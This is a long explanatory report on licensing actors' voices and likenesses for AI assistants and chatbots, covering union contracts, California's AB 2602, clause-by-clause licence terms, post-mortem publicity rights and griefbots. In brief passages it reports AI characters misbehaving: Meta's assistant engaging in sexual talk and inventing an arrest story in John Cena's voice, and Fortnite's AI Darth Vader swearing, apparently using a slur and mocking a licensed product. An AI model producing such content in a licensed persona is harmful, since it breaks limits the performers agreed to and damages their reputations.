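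The employers' offer included another exception relevant to assistants. A developer would not have to ask the performer if it got the replica from a third party that the performer had authorised to supply it. If an actor put their voice on a marketplace like ElevenLabs's, a developer could then use it in a game without further negotiation. The actor's protection would depend on their agreement with the marketplace.

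The replica rules apply only if the result is "objectively identifiable" as a particular performer. SAG-AFTRA (2025) objected to this during the negotiations, in a chart comparing the two sides' positions, because games performers mostly play characters who are not recognisable as them. The union wanted employers to use ordinary business records to show whose work they had used. It also complained that performers might lose their protection if a developer blended several voices. The employers' later offer covered performers whom people could identify "in the role of a character", such as the actor behind a well-known monster, but it did little for blended voices. If a company built an assistant's voice from fifty actors and nobody could recognise any of them, it would probably owe them nothing under the replica rules.

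Within 90 days of a game's release, the developer must give performers a report of which characters used their replicas and how it calculated their pay. Performers can use the report to check their pay, but it does not have to include what a live character has been saying, which would probably interest them more. Most of a live character's conversations may also take place after the 90 days have passed.

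### The 2026 TV/Theatrical Agreement

The current film and television contract runs from 1 July 2026 to 30 June 2030. Screen Daily reported that 91.4% of voters approved it. Martin Cid Magazine reported turnout of 19.25%, so about 18% of eligible members voted in favour.

The contract closes a gap in the definition of an employment-based replica. By 2026 a studio could build a replica from footage it had already shot for the film, without scanning the actor. The Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) explains that such a replica now counts as employment-based even though the actor did nothing extra to create it. The actor gets the same rights to consent and payment as one who was scanned.

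Independently created replicas now have a minimum price too. The producer must pay at least the day performer rate, currently $1,283, plus residuals if a human actor would have earned them for the same performance. The performer can still ask for more.

In films that start shooting on or after 1 July 2027, producers will also need an actor's consent before they use a replica to dub the actor into another language. They must also have an "articulable business reason" for asking to scan someone, although they do not automatically have to reveal it. An actor who suspects that a studio is building a library of faces would therefore have to ask for the reason, or have the union ask.

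The rules on selling a replica could eventually affect AI companies. A studio owns the replicas it makes from an actor's work on a film, but needs consent to use them. Under the current rules, a studio that sells a replica remains responsible for the contract's protections unless the union approves the buyer's finances and the buyer promises in writing to follow the rules, including arbitration. An AI company that bought an actor's replica from a studio might have to accept union terms even if it had never hired an actor. If it refused, the studio would remain responsible and so would have a strong reason to control what the company did with the replica.

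The contract also discourages studios from inventing a performer to avoid replica fees. Producers declare that they do not intend to use a synthetic performer in a human role unless it adds "significant additional value", even compared with a replica of a real actor. TheWrap reported that the two sides had not agreed on a definition of the phrase. An arbitrator may have to define it, and can award the union more than a human actor would have earned in the role.

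### Reuse, strikes and training

The four main contracts differ in what an employer can do with a replica after the original job.

| Contract | Use in another project | Use during a strike | Training AI on performances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film and television, 2023 | New consent, unless the producer named the projects in advance | Allowed if the performer had consented before the strike | No limit |
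| Commercials, 2025 | Allowed for the same advertiser and product line if the original description covers it | Consent to new performances is suspended | Only with the union's consent |
| Video games, 2025 | New consent, except within a named series of games | Performers can suspend consent to new material | No rule in the employers' final offer |
| Film and television, 2026 | As in 2023 | Forbidden if the use needs consent and the performer could refuse to work | The studio must notify the union of certain paid licences |

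Without strike rules, a studio could replace a striking actor with a replica. The 2023 contract allowed a studio to keep using a replica throughout a strike if the actor had already agreed to that use. The 2026 contract mostly prevents this.

In the games negotiations, the employers offered to let performers suspend their consent during a strike, except for replicas that a developer had already built into a game for real-time dialogue. The developer could not have used such a replica to record lines for a sequel, but the existing character would have kept generating new lines for players. Employers wanted the exception because switching off the voice could break a game that people had already bought. But it would have covered the kind of replica that produces the most new speech. Under similar terms, an AI assistant would keep generating speech in an actor's voice during a strike.

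The Commercials Contract is much stricter than the others on AI training. A producer may not use work done under it to train generative AI, or let anyone else do so, unless the union agrees. Because the decision is the union's, a company cannot get permission by approaching actors one by one.

The 2026 film contract requires only that a studio tell the union about a training licence and, if asked, meet to discuss it. These duties apply only if the studio is paid, the licensee is an unaffiliated company, and the AI system will be commercially available to the public. A studio that trained its own private model on its films would not have to notify the union. The union could not block a licence to an AI company, although the discussion could cover whether performers should get some of the money.

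### Did the union concede too much?

Some members opposed the 2023 terms. The Los Angeles Times' *SAG-AFTRA leaders defend AI protections* (2023) reported that 86% of the union's national board had approved the deal. Shaan Sharma, a board member who voted against it, objected that studios could refuse to hire anyone who would not agree to a replica, and he called consent obtained at the time of employment "coercion."

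When members asked whether a producer could refuse to hire them for withholding consent, SAG-AFTRA answered, "The short answer is yes." It argued that producers had already been making scans a condition of employment, often in the small print or by surprise on the day of filming. Actors would now at least know in advance and could decide whether they still wanted the job.

Sharma is right that notice doesn't help much if every studio makes the same demand. An actor with rent to pay may sign whatever the contract contains. The ban on blanket consent protects actors better, because it limits what a studio can demand when they sign. The studio can make a replica for this film a condition of the job, but it has to ask again for the next film, when the actor may be better known and able to refuse. Coercion is also less of a concern with the stars whose voices AI companies have mostly wanted than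 it would be with an unknown actor auditioning to be the face or voice of an assistant.

Critics also worried that vague wording would give studios too much discretion. Producers could alter a performance without consent if it remained "substantially as scripted", and the descriptions they gave actors only had to be "reasonably" specific. SAG-AFTRA replied that an arbitrator would insist on a specific description, and invited members to report inadequate ones.

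Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, said that no strike of any length could have stopped AI, and that staying out longer would not have increased the union's leverage. Fran Drescher, then its president, argued that the union needed some language in the contract that it could improve later. The union had also told members that an outright ban could have unintended consequences, because it could not control companies outside its agreements. This is a serious concern for assistants, because if union actors could not license their voices at all, an AI company could hire someone else.

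The 2026 contract gives some support to Drescher's strategy. It limits "scripted" to scripts the performer had received by their last day performing the scene, so a producer can no longer justify an alteration by rewriting the script afterwards. It also sets a minimum price where there had been none and requires consent for dubbing, a requirement the union had defended leaving out in 2023. Sean Astin, Drescher's successor, called the contract "a very strong deal that builds on the gains of 2023", according to Screen Global Production's *SAG-AFTRA reveals details of new four-year deal with producers* (2026).

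But the union has not won everything its critics wanted. Studios can still turn down an actor who refuses to be replicated and license films for AI training without the actors' permission. The commercials and games contracts end in 2028, and the film contract ends in mid-2030. The games talks will probably be the union's first chance to ask for real-time payments that rise with the number of people who talk to a replica.

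## Consent and contract terms when the replica composes its own words

An actor can't read an assistant's lines before agreeing to the job, as they could with a film script, because the assistant composes them as it talks to users. Approving the lines afterwards is also impractical. The assistant in the earlier pay example, with 100,000 daily users, would speak nine million lines a day. An actor checking one line a second without stopping would need 104 days to review one day's output.

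Performers can therefore agree only to the kind of product that will use their voice and the limits on it. Some have agreed to very few limits. The Japan Times (2025) reported on the South Korean actor Simon Lee, one of scores of people who had licensed their images to AI marketing companies. Lee later found his likeness promoting questionable health cures on TikTok and Instagram, sometimes as a surgeon or a gynaecologist. His contract prevented him from getting the videos removed.

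### California's AB 2602

Since 1 January 2025, AB 2602 has made some contract clauses on digital replicas unenforceable in California. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2602* (2024), an analysis for legislators, quotes the kind of clause the law targeted, which gave a company rights to a performer's actual or simulated voice "throughout the universe and in perpetuity" for no extra pay.

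The law, now California Legislature's *Labor Code section 927*, applies to agreements for personal or professional services. A clause is unenforceable only if it meets all three of these conditions:

- **Replacement of work:** The clause lets the company create and use a replica in place of work the person would otherwise have performed in person.
- **No specific description:** The clause lacks a "reasonably specific description" of the intended uses. The company can still rely on a vague clause if the uses fit the contract's terms and the fundamental character of the original recording.
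- **No proper representation:** Neither a lawyer nor a suitable union represented the person. The lawyer must have negotiated the replica rights, and the person must have signed or initialled clear and conspicuous commercial terms. The union must represent workers who do the proposed work, under a collective agreement that expressly addresses replicas.

SAG-AFTRA and the bill's author, Ash Kalra, suggested that a replica clause is enforceable only if it specifically describes the replica's uses and the performer had representation. Perkins Coie's *In a Single Day, California Enacts Five Bills Tackling Digital Replicas* (2024) points out that under the statute's plain wording either is enough. A vague clause is therefore still enforceable if a star's lawyer negotiated it. The law mostly helps performers who sign without a lawyer, including some who have an agent. Two lawyers wrote in Bloomberg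 Government's *Digital Replica Legislation Demands Precise Contract Language* (2025) that a deal memo from an agent or manager probably would not count as representation.

The first version of Kalra's bill, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2602* (2024), was stricter. It also covered the use of a performer's voice and likeness to train generative AI, and its test was whether the contract would "clearly define and detail all of the proposed uses". An assistant's developer could hardly have met that standard. Legislators replaced it with "reasonably specific", a phrase they took from the union's film contract.

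Even the final version fits assistants poorly, because a developer could argue, as it could over union pay, that its replica replaces no work, so its clause is valid however vague. Glukhov (2024) raised a similar problem in *California enacts new protections against digital replicas created by generative artificial intelligence*, using the example of a replica that plays the guitar brilliantly when the real performer plays only a little. The actor could reply that voicing an assistant is ordinary paid work and that only the quantity is new.

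California's law also applies only to a new performance "fixed" on or after 1 January 2025. In copyright law, fixing a performance roughly means recording it in a lasting form. A developer that keeps no audio of its assistant's answers might argue that it has fixed nothing, although the statute's definition of a replica includes transmissions. The Illinois General Assembly used the same word in a parallel rule for performances from 2026. New York's *Contracts for the creation and use of digital replicas* (New York State Senate, 2025) has a similar three-part test but omits "fixed", so a developer could not make this argument there.

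When a clause fails, the rest of the contract stays in force, including any promise of exclusivity. An actor could therefore stop an assistant from using their voice and still be unable to license that voice to a competitor.

### Would "conversation with the public" be specific enough?

No court appears to have decided how specific a description must be, so the following is an interpretation. Suppose an actor without a lawyer or union signs a clause that allows a replica of their voice to be used for "conversation with the public". If the other conditions are met, the clause would probably be too vague, because it tells the actor that the replica will talk but not whether it will discuss recipes or engage in sexual role-play.

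The developer's best defence is the exception for uses that fit the contract and the original recording. If the contract was plainly for an assistant and the actor recorded friendly answers to everyday questions, giving a recipe fits both, but role-play does not. A court could arguably enforce the clause for recipes but not for role-play, because the statute makes a clause unenforceable only as it relates to a particular new performance.

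A safer description would limit the conversations. It could allow "spoken answers in English from the company's general assistant, under the assistant's own name, on its phone app and smart glasses, for three years", and exclude sexual content, political persuasion and endorsements. The actor still wouldn't know the assistant's exact words in advance, but this description is more detailed than the one sentence about a floating character that SAG-AFTRA accepted as an adequate description of future yogurt commercials.

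### What is known of Meta's negotiations

Stars such as Judi Dench depend on what their lawyers can negotiate. Meta's talks with actors' representatives in 2024 stalled over how broadly Meta could use the actors' voices. According to Shaw, Meta had discussed both a digital assistant like Apple's Siri and a chatbot that could serve as a friend. An actor might be willing to announce the weather but not to be a lonely person's companion, and the broad rights Meta wanted could have covered both.

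Meta was rushing to finish the deals before a September event, which presumably strengthened the actors' position, but nobody has published the final contracts. The Wall Street Journal described Meta's promise about sexually explicit discussions only as an assurance, whereas Fortune (2025) said the contracts themselves restricted such use. An actor can normally sue over a broken contract term, but a promise made during the talks may be worthless if the signed contract omits it. Neither account explained what the actors could do if the restriction failed, as it did in the Journal's tests.

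### A licence, clause by clause

Suppose Joan Pickering, an invented television actress, is about to license her voice for a company's general assistant. The assistant is a level 1 product, and she wants it to stay at that level.

The contract should list which features Joan Pickering is licensing. If it covers her "likeness", the company could write a new system prompt and offer a chatbot that claims to be her. She should license only her voice and the use of her name in the menu where users select it. The company might also alter her cloned voice until nobody recognised it and then stop paying her. Equity New Zealand's *Voice Actor Generative AI Agreement* (2025), a template contract, prevents this by forbidding the company from using the actor's recordings to generate any soundalike or similar voice.

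Pickering will also want to bar certain topics, but the company cannot honestly promise that a language model will never raise them. If the company promised only "reasonable efforts", she could rarely prove that it had broken the promise. ElevenLabs' *Voice Library Addendum* (2026) sets terms for people who share clones of their own voices. These owners can turn on moderation that checks the text a customer wants the voice to speak, but ElevenLabs does not guarantee that it will stop prohibited text. If an owner turns it on later, it applies only to new customers. Pickering could instead ask for a maximum failure rate on an agreed test and the right to suspend the voice if the assistant exceeds it.

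Her representatives would then approve the assistant by testing a sample of its conversations. If they found no violations in 3,000 randomly chosen conversations, they could be about 95% confident that the true rate was below 0.1%. At 100,000 conversations a day, that could still mean up to 100 violations daily. They would also need a separate test in which people try to make the assistant break the rules, and would have to repeat both tests whenever the company changed the model. Microsoft's *Limited Access* terms for custom voices contain a weaker form of approval, which restricts customers to purposes approved at registration but does not involve sampling what the voice later says.

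The company may want to use Pickering's recordings to train other models, which could then voice characters that compete with her for work. According to Terms.Law's *What ElevenLabs's Terms Actually Say*, ElevenLabs keeps a perpetual, irrevocable licence to train its models on users' voice data, though it promises not to sell a voice as a standalone product without explicit permission. SAG-AFTRA's *Ethovox Foundational Voice Model Agreement* (2024) treats training as a separate, paid use. Ethovox was using many performers' recordings to build a general voice model as a base for individual replicas. It had to bargain with the union before using the recordings for anything else. The agreement was due to expire in October 2025 unless the parties extended it. Pickering's contract should also cover transcripts of users' conversations with her voice, since a company could train on them too.

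An exclusivity clause could cost her more than the licence earns. A ban on "any AI use" of her voice might rule out audiobooks and games as well as rival assistants, and the ban would remain even if AB 2602 cancelled the replica clause. She could limit the ban to named competitors and end it when the company stops using her voice.

A long licence would hold Pickering to today's price even if she became more famous. The NO FAKES Act would cap her licence at ten years, but three years is more sensible for a product that may change completely within a year. Ethovox's performers consented for as long as the company used its model, a term that is easier to justify because the company also had to keep paying them.

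Pickering needs access to the company's records to check her pay and the topic limits. Ethovox had to open its unredacted books to SAG-AFTRA within 90 days of a request. The union added in its *Frequently Asked Questions* (2024) that Ethovox would tell performers what each licensee was using the model for. Neither term would show her what an assistant had said. Users' conversations are private, so an independent auditor could read a random sample with identifying details removed and report violations to her.

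A thief who copied Pickering's voice model could use it for telephone fraud, and she could not change her voice as she would a stolen password. Ethovox had to take "commercially reasonable" security measures and promptly notify affected performers of a breach. It also had to cover performers' liability if someone sued them over its use of their recordings. Pickering should ask for the same liability protection, because a user who follows bad medical advice given in her voice might sue her along with the company.

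If the company is sold, Pickering may end up working for a buyer she would have refused. A buyer won Character.AI's platform at auction after the company's bankruptcy in October 2026. The Ethovox agreement treated performers' consent as expired after a transfer until the buyer accepted the contract's terms and SAG-AFTRA approved. SAG-AFTRA tells members that a new owner of replicas made under its film and television contracts would need their consent for any future use. Pickering's clause should also cover a sale of the company's shares, which can change who controls her voice without transferring the contract. Even then, an American bankruptcy court can sometimes override contractual limits on transfers.

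Simon Lee had no right to withdraw. ElevenLabs lets people remove a shared voice at any time, but customers who have added it can keep using it until a notice period ends, and anything they have generated remains available. The owner may earn a higher rate by choosing a longer notice period, but cannot shorten it later. An assistant's developer can switch to another voice quickly, so Pickering could reasonably ask for a 30-day notice period if she changes her mind and immediate suspension after a serious breach.

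After Pickering withdraws her consent, the company should delete her original recordings, her cloned voice and any model weights it trained on them. SAG-AFTRA's *Addendum to the 2022 Audio Commercials Contract* (2024) placed a similar duty on Narrativ, the advertising platform. A company can comply if it stores her clone separately or fine-tuned a copy of a model only for her persona. It cannot easily comply if it included her recordings in the training data for a general voice model, so Pickering should settle the training clause before she hands over any recordings.

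### A flat fee or payment per minute

Suppose the company offers Pickering a flat fee of $1 million. If the assistant speaks in her voice for 10 million minutes, the fee works out to 10 cents a minute. The table compares this fee with per-minute rates of 10 cents and 1 cent. The usage figures and the 10-cent rate are illustrative. The 1-cent rate is the most that ElevenLabs pays voice owners under its Addendum for use in customers' conversational agents.

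| Minutes spoken in her voice | Value of the $1 million fee per minute | Total pay at 10 cents a minute | Total pay at 1 cent a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | $1 | $100,000 | $10,000 |
| 10 million | 10 cents | $1 million | $100,000 |
| 100 million | 1 cent | $10 million | $1 million |
| 1 billion | 0.1 cents | $100 million | $10 million |

The assistant with 100,000 daily users would speak for 219 million minutes a year, so even at 1 cent a minute Pickering would earn about $2.2 million. But ElevenLabs pays nothing when customers use a voice on a free plan, and many people use assistants without paying, so her contract would have to count free users' minutes as well.

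A flat fee is safer for the performer if the product fails. Meta's celebrity characters attracted few followers, and the star who reportedly received $5 million would probably have earned far less by the minute. Payment per minute also gives Pickering a financial interest in long conversations, even with people who would be better off calling a friend. The company would have a reason to steer users towards cheaper voices. A guaranteed minimum plus a smaller payment per minute would share the risk but would not remove either incentive.

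A share of revenue is another option. Ethovox had to divide at least 3.6% of its model's gross revenue among performers according to the hours of audio each had supplied. If the model earned $10 million, they would share at least $360,000, and someone who had supplied 10 of 1,000 hours would get at least $3,600. This works when customers pay for the voice model itself. An assistant's revenue is harder to attribute to Pickering's voice, because customers also pay for other abilities, such as fixing spreadsheets.

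The method of payment affects how easily a licensor can withdraw. If she takes $1 million for three years and withdraws after one, the company may ask for two-thirds of it back, and she may already have spent it. If she were paid per minute, she would lose future income but owe nothing.

### Can anyone give informed consent to unknown speech?

The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2602* (2024) quotes a SAG-AFTRA statement arguing that performers who agree to the use of their "digital self" must do so "with informed consent". On a strict view, performers cannot give informed consent to an assistant that composes its own words. Consent matters morally because people understand what they are allowing, and a performer cannot understand sentences that do not yet exist.

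The lawyer Alyssa Malchiodi said in The Star's *They sold their likeness to AI platforms* (2025) that the clients she had worked with did not fully understand what they were agreeing to, and she criticised contracts with perpetual and irrevocable terms. A lawyer could have explained those terms before the clients signed, but neither a lawyer nor the company can tell Pickering what the assistant will say to a particular user in two years' time.

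However, the strict view would also rule out forms of consent that are valid. Patients consent to operations without knowing exactly what the surgeon will find, and people donate tissue to research collections for studies that nobody has designed yet. Both groups need to understand the purpose, the main risks and the limits. Pickering can learn the same things about an assistant, and she can test it before she signs.

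These comparisons have a weakness. A surgeon has a duty to act in the patient's interest, and an ethics committee typically reviews new studies that use donated tissue, but an assistant's developer has its own commercial interests, and some users will try to make the assistant say things Pickering would hate. The value of her consent therefore depends on the limits and on who enforces them.

The limits also depend on how the parties describe the use. John Cena agreed to let Meta's assistant answer questions in his voice. When a tester asked it a question, it answered with a story in which he was arrested. In one sense Cena had agreed to that answer, but he would almost certainly have refused if Meta had described it to him. A list of barred topics can rule out foreseeable cases like this one, but it will miss others because nobody can list everything users might ask.

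Continuing control is a possible remedy. NAVA's *fAIr Voices*, a guide from an American voice actors' association, describes agreements under which Ethovox's clients may use its voice models only subject to "the ongoing control by talent over usage". If Pickering can review the assistant's record every few months and withdraw, she can make a series of smaller decisions, each with more knowledge of how the assistant behaves, instead of consenting at the outset to three years of unknown speech.

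This control has gaps. Pickering cannot take back what a user has already heard, or object to a private conversation that no auditor sampled. Her right to withdraw is also of little use if she cannot afford to repay her fee. Later control can help her make an informed decision to continue, though it comes too late to inform her original consent. Because she knows least at the start, the contract could begin with a three-month trial among a few thousand users who have agreed to let her auditor read their conversations. The company would then need her signature again before offering the voice to everyone else.

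## Estates and the likenesses of the dead

An actress who licenses her voice to an AI assistant can check what it has said and withdraw if she dislikes it. After her death, someone else has to do both, and their ability to do so depends largely on a post-mortem right of publicity, which passes to heirs or an estate and lasts a set number of years. American states have created these rights fairly recently. California's courts held in 1979 that a celebrity's right of publicity ended at death, and the legislature reversed this by statute in 1984. New York had no post-mortem right until 2021.

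### Inheriting a voice in three states

California's statute, reprinted with its latest changes in the California Legislature's *AB 1836* (2024), protects people whose name, voice, signature, photograph or likeness had commercial value when they died, or gained it because they died. The right lasts 70 years. Its owner can leave it to anyone by will or trust. If a will doesn't mention the right, the right passes with everything else the will doesn't specifically give away.

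If there is no will, trust or contract, the right goes to the closest family. If an actor leaves a husband and two daughters, the husband gets half and each daughter gets a quarter. A licence needs the agreement of people who together hold more than half, so the husband and one daughter could license a chatbot of the actor over the other daughter's objection, but the husband could not do it alone. If the actor leaves no spouse, children, grandchildren or parents, the right ends, even if a brother survives. Heirs also have to register their claim with the state, and they cannot recover damages for anything that happened before they registered.

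AB 1836 closed a gap in this scheme. The older rule covers merchandise and advertising but exempts films, plays and songs, so a studio could put a computer-generated dead actor in a new film without asking the heirs. Since 2025, anyone who makes or distributes a digital replica of a dead personality in an "expressive audiovisual work or sound recording" has needed the heirs' consent. Violators owe the heirs $10,000 or actual damages, whichever is greater. The minimum under the merchandise rule is $750. Exceptions cover news, criticism, scholarship, satire and parody, fleeting uses, and documentary or biographical portrayals that don't give the false impression of being authentic recordings.

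The new rule suits films better than assistants. An animated chatbot with a face and a voice might count as an audiovisual work, but a voice that answers questions aloud and keeps no recording does not fit well as either an audiovisual work or a sound recording. The heirs could rely instead on the merchandise rule, which covers a voice used "on or in products". If "voice" there means only the person's actual voice, as it did in Bette Midler's case, the rule does not cover imitations. The common law claim that Midler won would not help the heirs either, because it does not survive death in California. A company that hired an impressionist to imitate a dead singer's voice for its assistant might therefore owe the heirs nothing.

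New York's post-mortem right of publicity lasts 40 years and covers only people whose permanent home was in the state when they died. The law professor Ochoa notes in *New York’s New Post-Mortem Right of Publicity Law Comes Into Effect* that, under an uncodified part of the act, it applies only to deaths on or after 29 May 2021. New York's replica rule covers only people who earned a living by acting, singing, dancing or playing an instrument, so the heirs of a television chef would have to rely on the rule for merchandise and advertising.

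Until recently, the replica rule covered only fictional characters in scripted works and live musical performances, and only if the public was likely to think the heirs had approved. A producer could avoid it by putting a disclaimer in the credits. The New York State Senate's *S. 8391* (2025) removed the disclaimer defence and extended the rule to audiovisual works and sound recordings generally, though defendants are now liable only if they know that the replica is unauthorised. The amendments took effect when the governor signed them on 11 December 2025, according to the law firm Mitchell Silberberg & Knupp.

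Tennessee protects everyone, famous or not. Its law, reproduced in *Redline Elvis Act* (2024) from Rothman's Roadmap to the Right of Publicity, gives heirs ten years of exclusive control. After that, they keep the right until someone proves that the heirs have not used it commercially for two years. The ELVIS Act made the right very easy to keep, because offering a recording for sale in which the person is recognisable now counts as use. The heirs of a singer whose albums stay on streaming services could keep the right indefinitely.

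| | California | New York | Tennessee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose heirs have a right | People with commercial value at death or because of it | The same, if they lived in New York and died on or after 29 May 2021 | Everyone |
| How long it lasts | 70 years | 40 years | 10 years, then as long as commercial use continues |
| Replica rule | Expressive audiovisual works and sound recordings | Audiovisual works, sound recordings and live music, for performers only | Any voice or likeness knowingly made available to the public without permission |
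| Minimum damages | $10,000 for replicas, $750 for merchandise and advertising | $2,000 | None |

If a singer died in 2026, the right to control the use of their likeness would last until 2096 in California and 2066 in New York. The NO FAKES Act would add a federal right lasting ten years, renewable up to a total of 70 years.

### Marilyn Monroe's two homes

Decades after Marilyn Monroe died, whether anyone owned her right of publicity depended on where her permanent home had been, as Judge Wardlaw describes in *Milton H. Greene Archives, Inc. v. Marilyn Monroe LLC* (2012). Monroe died in August 1962 in a house she owned in Los Angeles, but she still kept a furnished apartment in New York.

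Marilyn Monroe's will left most of the remainder of her estate to her acting coach, Lee Strasberg, and a smaller share to her psychiatrist. Her executor wanted to avoid California's inheritance tax, so he told the state that she had been a resident of New York. Her housekeeper, her former secretary and two friends swore that she had meant to return there. California accepted this and collected $777.63 in tax. In the 1990s, the estate used the same argument to defeat a woman who claimed to be Monroe's daughter and who would have had a better case under California law.

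Strasberg's share had passed to his widow, Anna, and the psychiatrist's to a children's clinic in London. Their company, Marilyn Monroe LLC, sued the archives of two photographers in 2005 for selling pictures of Monroe. A federal court ruled in 2007 that Monroe could not have left anyone a right that did not exist in 1962. California's legislature promptly changed the law to treat people who had died before 1985 as having owned the right when they died.

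California law would have protected Monroe's likeness until 2032 if she had been a Californian. The company now argued that she was, but the appeals court refused to let it change its position after the estate had spent forty years persuading courts and tax officials that she was not. Under New York law, any right of publicity had ended when she died.

Marilyn Monroe's executor declared her a New York resident for tax purposes, which later prevented her estate from claiming a right of publicity. He could hardly have foreseen this, because nobody could inherit such a right at the time. The choice proved expensive, as Monroe had earned her estate $27 million in 2011, according to Forbes figures cited in *Marilyn Monroe's Image is Cast Into the Public Domain* (Ochoa, 2012). New York's 2021 law does not help the estate either, because it excludes people who died before it took effect, and Monroe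 died in 1962.

### Darth Vader in Fortnite

In May 2025, Epic Games let players of its video game *Fortnite* recruit Darth Vader to their team and talk to him aloud. The character replied in the voice of James Earl Jones, who voiced Vader in the *Star Wars* films and died in 2024. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash generated the replies and ElevenLabs' Flash v2.5 converted them to speech, according to Epic's *This Will Be a Day Long Remembered* (2025). Epic thanked Jones's estate, and his family said he had always wanted fans of all ages to keep experiencing the voice.

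Few replicas of a dead person have had better permission than the one of Jones's voice. Disney, which owns Vader, consulted the family closely. Jones had reportedly signed over the AI rights to his voice, and in 2022 he worked with the company Respeecher on a younger version of it for a television show. He may not have pictured live conversations with strangers when he approved a synthetic voice for scripted television, but his family knew what Epic was planning and agreed.

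On the AI Darth Vader's first day in Fortnite, a player swore at him and he swore back. Epic corrected the swearing within 30 minutes, according to GamesRadar+'s *Fortnite adds a generative AI Darth Vader*. Game File's *AI Darth Vader curses in Fortnite, prompting Epic to rush some clean-up* describes another clip in which he appeared to use an anti-gay slur. Epic said he had been responding to a prompt about "carcinogens". Epic had written instructions and filters beforehand, and someone who examined the game's code found bans on sexual language, politics and much else. Vader would also leave the team of any player who kept trying to make him break the rules, and children needed a parent's permission to talk to him.

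Vader also created a commercial problem, much like the one Meta had with its character Coco. The game contained an officially licensed Jeep, and when a player agreed that it was uninspiring, Vader replied that the Force was "a far more potent ally than any Jeep Wrangler". The line suited the character but may have been less welcome to Jeep. Jones's family had approved the character but had no way to approve this line or the swearing.

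Three days after the launch, SAG-AFTRA filed an unfair labour practice charge with the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the federal agency that handles such complaints. The charge named Llama Productions, an Epic subsidiary that had signed the union's contract. SAG-AFTRA alleged that the company had used AI-generated voices to replace work covered by the contract, without notifying the union or bargaining with it.

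In a statement, the union, SAG-AFTRA, celebrated the estate's right to license Jones's voice but said it was protecting other members, including those who used to match Vader's "iconic rhythm and tone" in video games. Jones had not needed to record every game himself, because living actors could imitate him. A licensed replica threatened those actors' work, which his family had no authority to give away.

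The NLRB never ruled on the argument. *Llama Productions LLC* (2025), its case record, shows that it approved a request to withdraw the charge on 16 July and closed the case. A week earlier, union members had approved the new video game contract with its rules for live characters. The union may have dropped the charge for that reason, but the record does not include a reason. Epic continued with the technology, and in April 2026 it introduced a feature that lets people who build their own *Fortnite* worlds add talking AI characters, according to Carcasole, in *SAG-AFTRA Files Unfair Labor Practice Charge Over AI Darth Vader In Fortnite*.

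### Digital Marilyn

The consent for Monroe's replica was much weaker. In March 2024 Soul Machines, a developer of animated AI characters, introduced Digital Marilyn, a chatbot with her face and voice. It ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and could talk for about 20 minutes. Engadget's *AI Marilyn Monroe adds to the list of dead celebrities digitally resurrected* reported that Soul Machines had made it with Authentic Brands Group, which owns the rights to Monroe's likeness. The other celebrities whose chatbots Soul Machines offered at the time were alive and could give their own consent.

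It is unclear what rights in Monroe's likeness Authentic could license after the 2012 ruling. It probably had no right of publicity to enforce in New York or California, although it may have had trademarks. Its approval made the product look official. Soul Machines wrote that it was as if "the spark of Marilyn herself" had entered the AI age. In a statement quoted by Fox News, an Authentic executive was more careful, saying that Monroe could "never be replaced or duplicated".

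Monroe left no known instructions about any of this. Her will shows who she wanted to have her money, which is weak evidence of who she would have trusted to decide what her replica says. Soul Machines went into receivership in February 2026, and its receivers looked for buyers (Hunter, 2026, *Soul Machines in receivership*). A living performer can object publicly if an unsuitable company buys the replica, but Monroe's protection depends on what Authentic put in the contract.

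### Chatbots made by relatives

Most dead people have no estate that sells licences. Their relatives and friends can still make a griefbot, a chatbot that imitates a dead person for someone who misses them. *Beloved Afterlives* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) compares four cases in which the dead person's involvement varied widely.

James Vlahos recorded about twelve hours of interviews with his father, John, who was dying of cancer. He built a program that matched users' questions to stories, jokes and songs, many of them in his father's recorded words. Michael Bommer, who also had terminal cancer, recorded 300 phrases for the company Eternos, whose system could answer new questions in his voice. Bommer welcomed the project, but his wife was unsure whether she would use it.

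Joshua Barbeau used a service called Project December to simulate his dead fiancée, Jessica Pereira. It generated new sentences in her style from old messages and a short description. Shi and DiFranzo found no public evidence that Pereira had agreed to this. Strangers also circulated synthetic videos of the dead Chinese celebrity Qiao Renliang greeting his fans. His father, who said nobody had consulted the family, asked for the footage to be removed.

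The right of publicity would not have helped Pereira's family much. California and New York require a person's likeness to have commercial value, and few private people's likenesses do. Tennessee protects everyone, but its rule on replicas is aimed at people who make a voice or likeness available to the public, and Barbeau's chats were private text. A family member who objects to a griefbot may have to rely on the company that runs it.

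Shi and DiFranzo examined the public web pages of 93 services, of which 53 concerned dead people and the rest covered dead pets or made personas and voices more generally. In 82 of the 93, information about consent or authority was missing, vague or generic, and the same number said little about how an outsider could object. To establish that uploaders were entitled to represent the person, 53 of the 93 accepted their word. One researcher did most of the coding. Because the study looked only at public pages, some companies may have better procedures than they advertise, though a relative without an account would struggle to find them.

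People who make these chatbots also disagree about them. *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions* (2026) quotes Character.AI users discussing bots of the dead. One compared them to the old custom of talking at gravesides and imagining the reply. Others worried that the chatbot would overwrite their real memories, and one called a bot of a dead child "nasty as hell". The graveside comparison is partly apt, but a mourner at a grave imagines the reply from memory, while a chatbot can produce a thought the dead person never had, which the mourner may later remember as the dead person's own.

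### Who should decide for the dead

The law in all three states treats heirs as stewards. Heirs often knew the person, and they can respond to technology the person never heard of, as Jones's family did. They can also keep monitoring how an assistant uses the person's likeness. A dead performer cannot review the assistant's record or withdraw, so without a living supervisor, only the company controls the replica.

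Heirs may also earn more by licensing a replica more freely, and the dead person cannot object to uses they might have found embarrassing. Control may eventually pass to people the dead person never chose, as when Monroe's psychiatrist left her share of Monroe's estate to a clinic. None of the three statutes requires heirs to follow the person's wishes. A contract the person signed while alive binds the heirs in California and New York, but someone who wants to forbid a replica has to arrange it, for example by leaving the right to a trust with instructions.

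A second view is that the person's recorded wishes should be decisive. A survey by Iwasaki, described in De Gruyter's *Resurrection Consent*, suggests that the public agrees. In August 2023, 222 American adults read about Catherine, a fictional woman in her twenties who dies in a car crash, and whose friends are considering a service that would recreate her as a virtual android. Respondents rated how socially acceptable this was on a five-point scale, first without knowing her wishes and then after receiving further information.

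| What respondents knew | Share who found it acceptable |
|---|---|
| Catherine's wishes are unknown | 11% |
| Her wishes are unknown, but her parents agree | 27% |
| She had agreed | 58% |
| She had objected | 3% |

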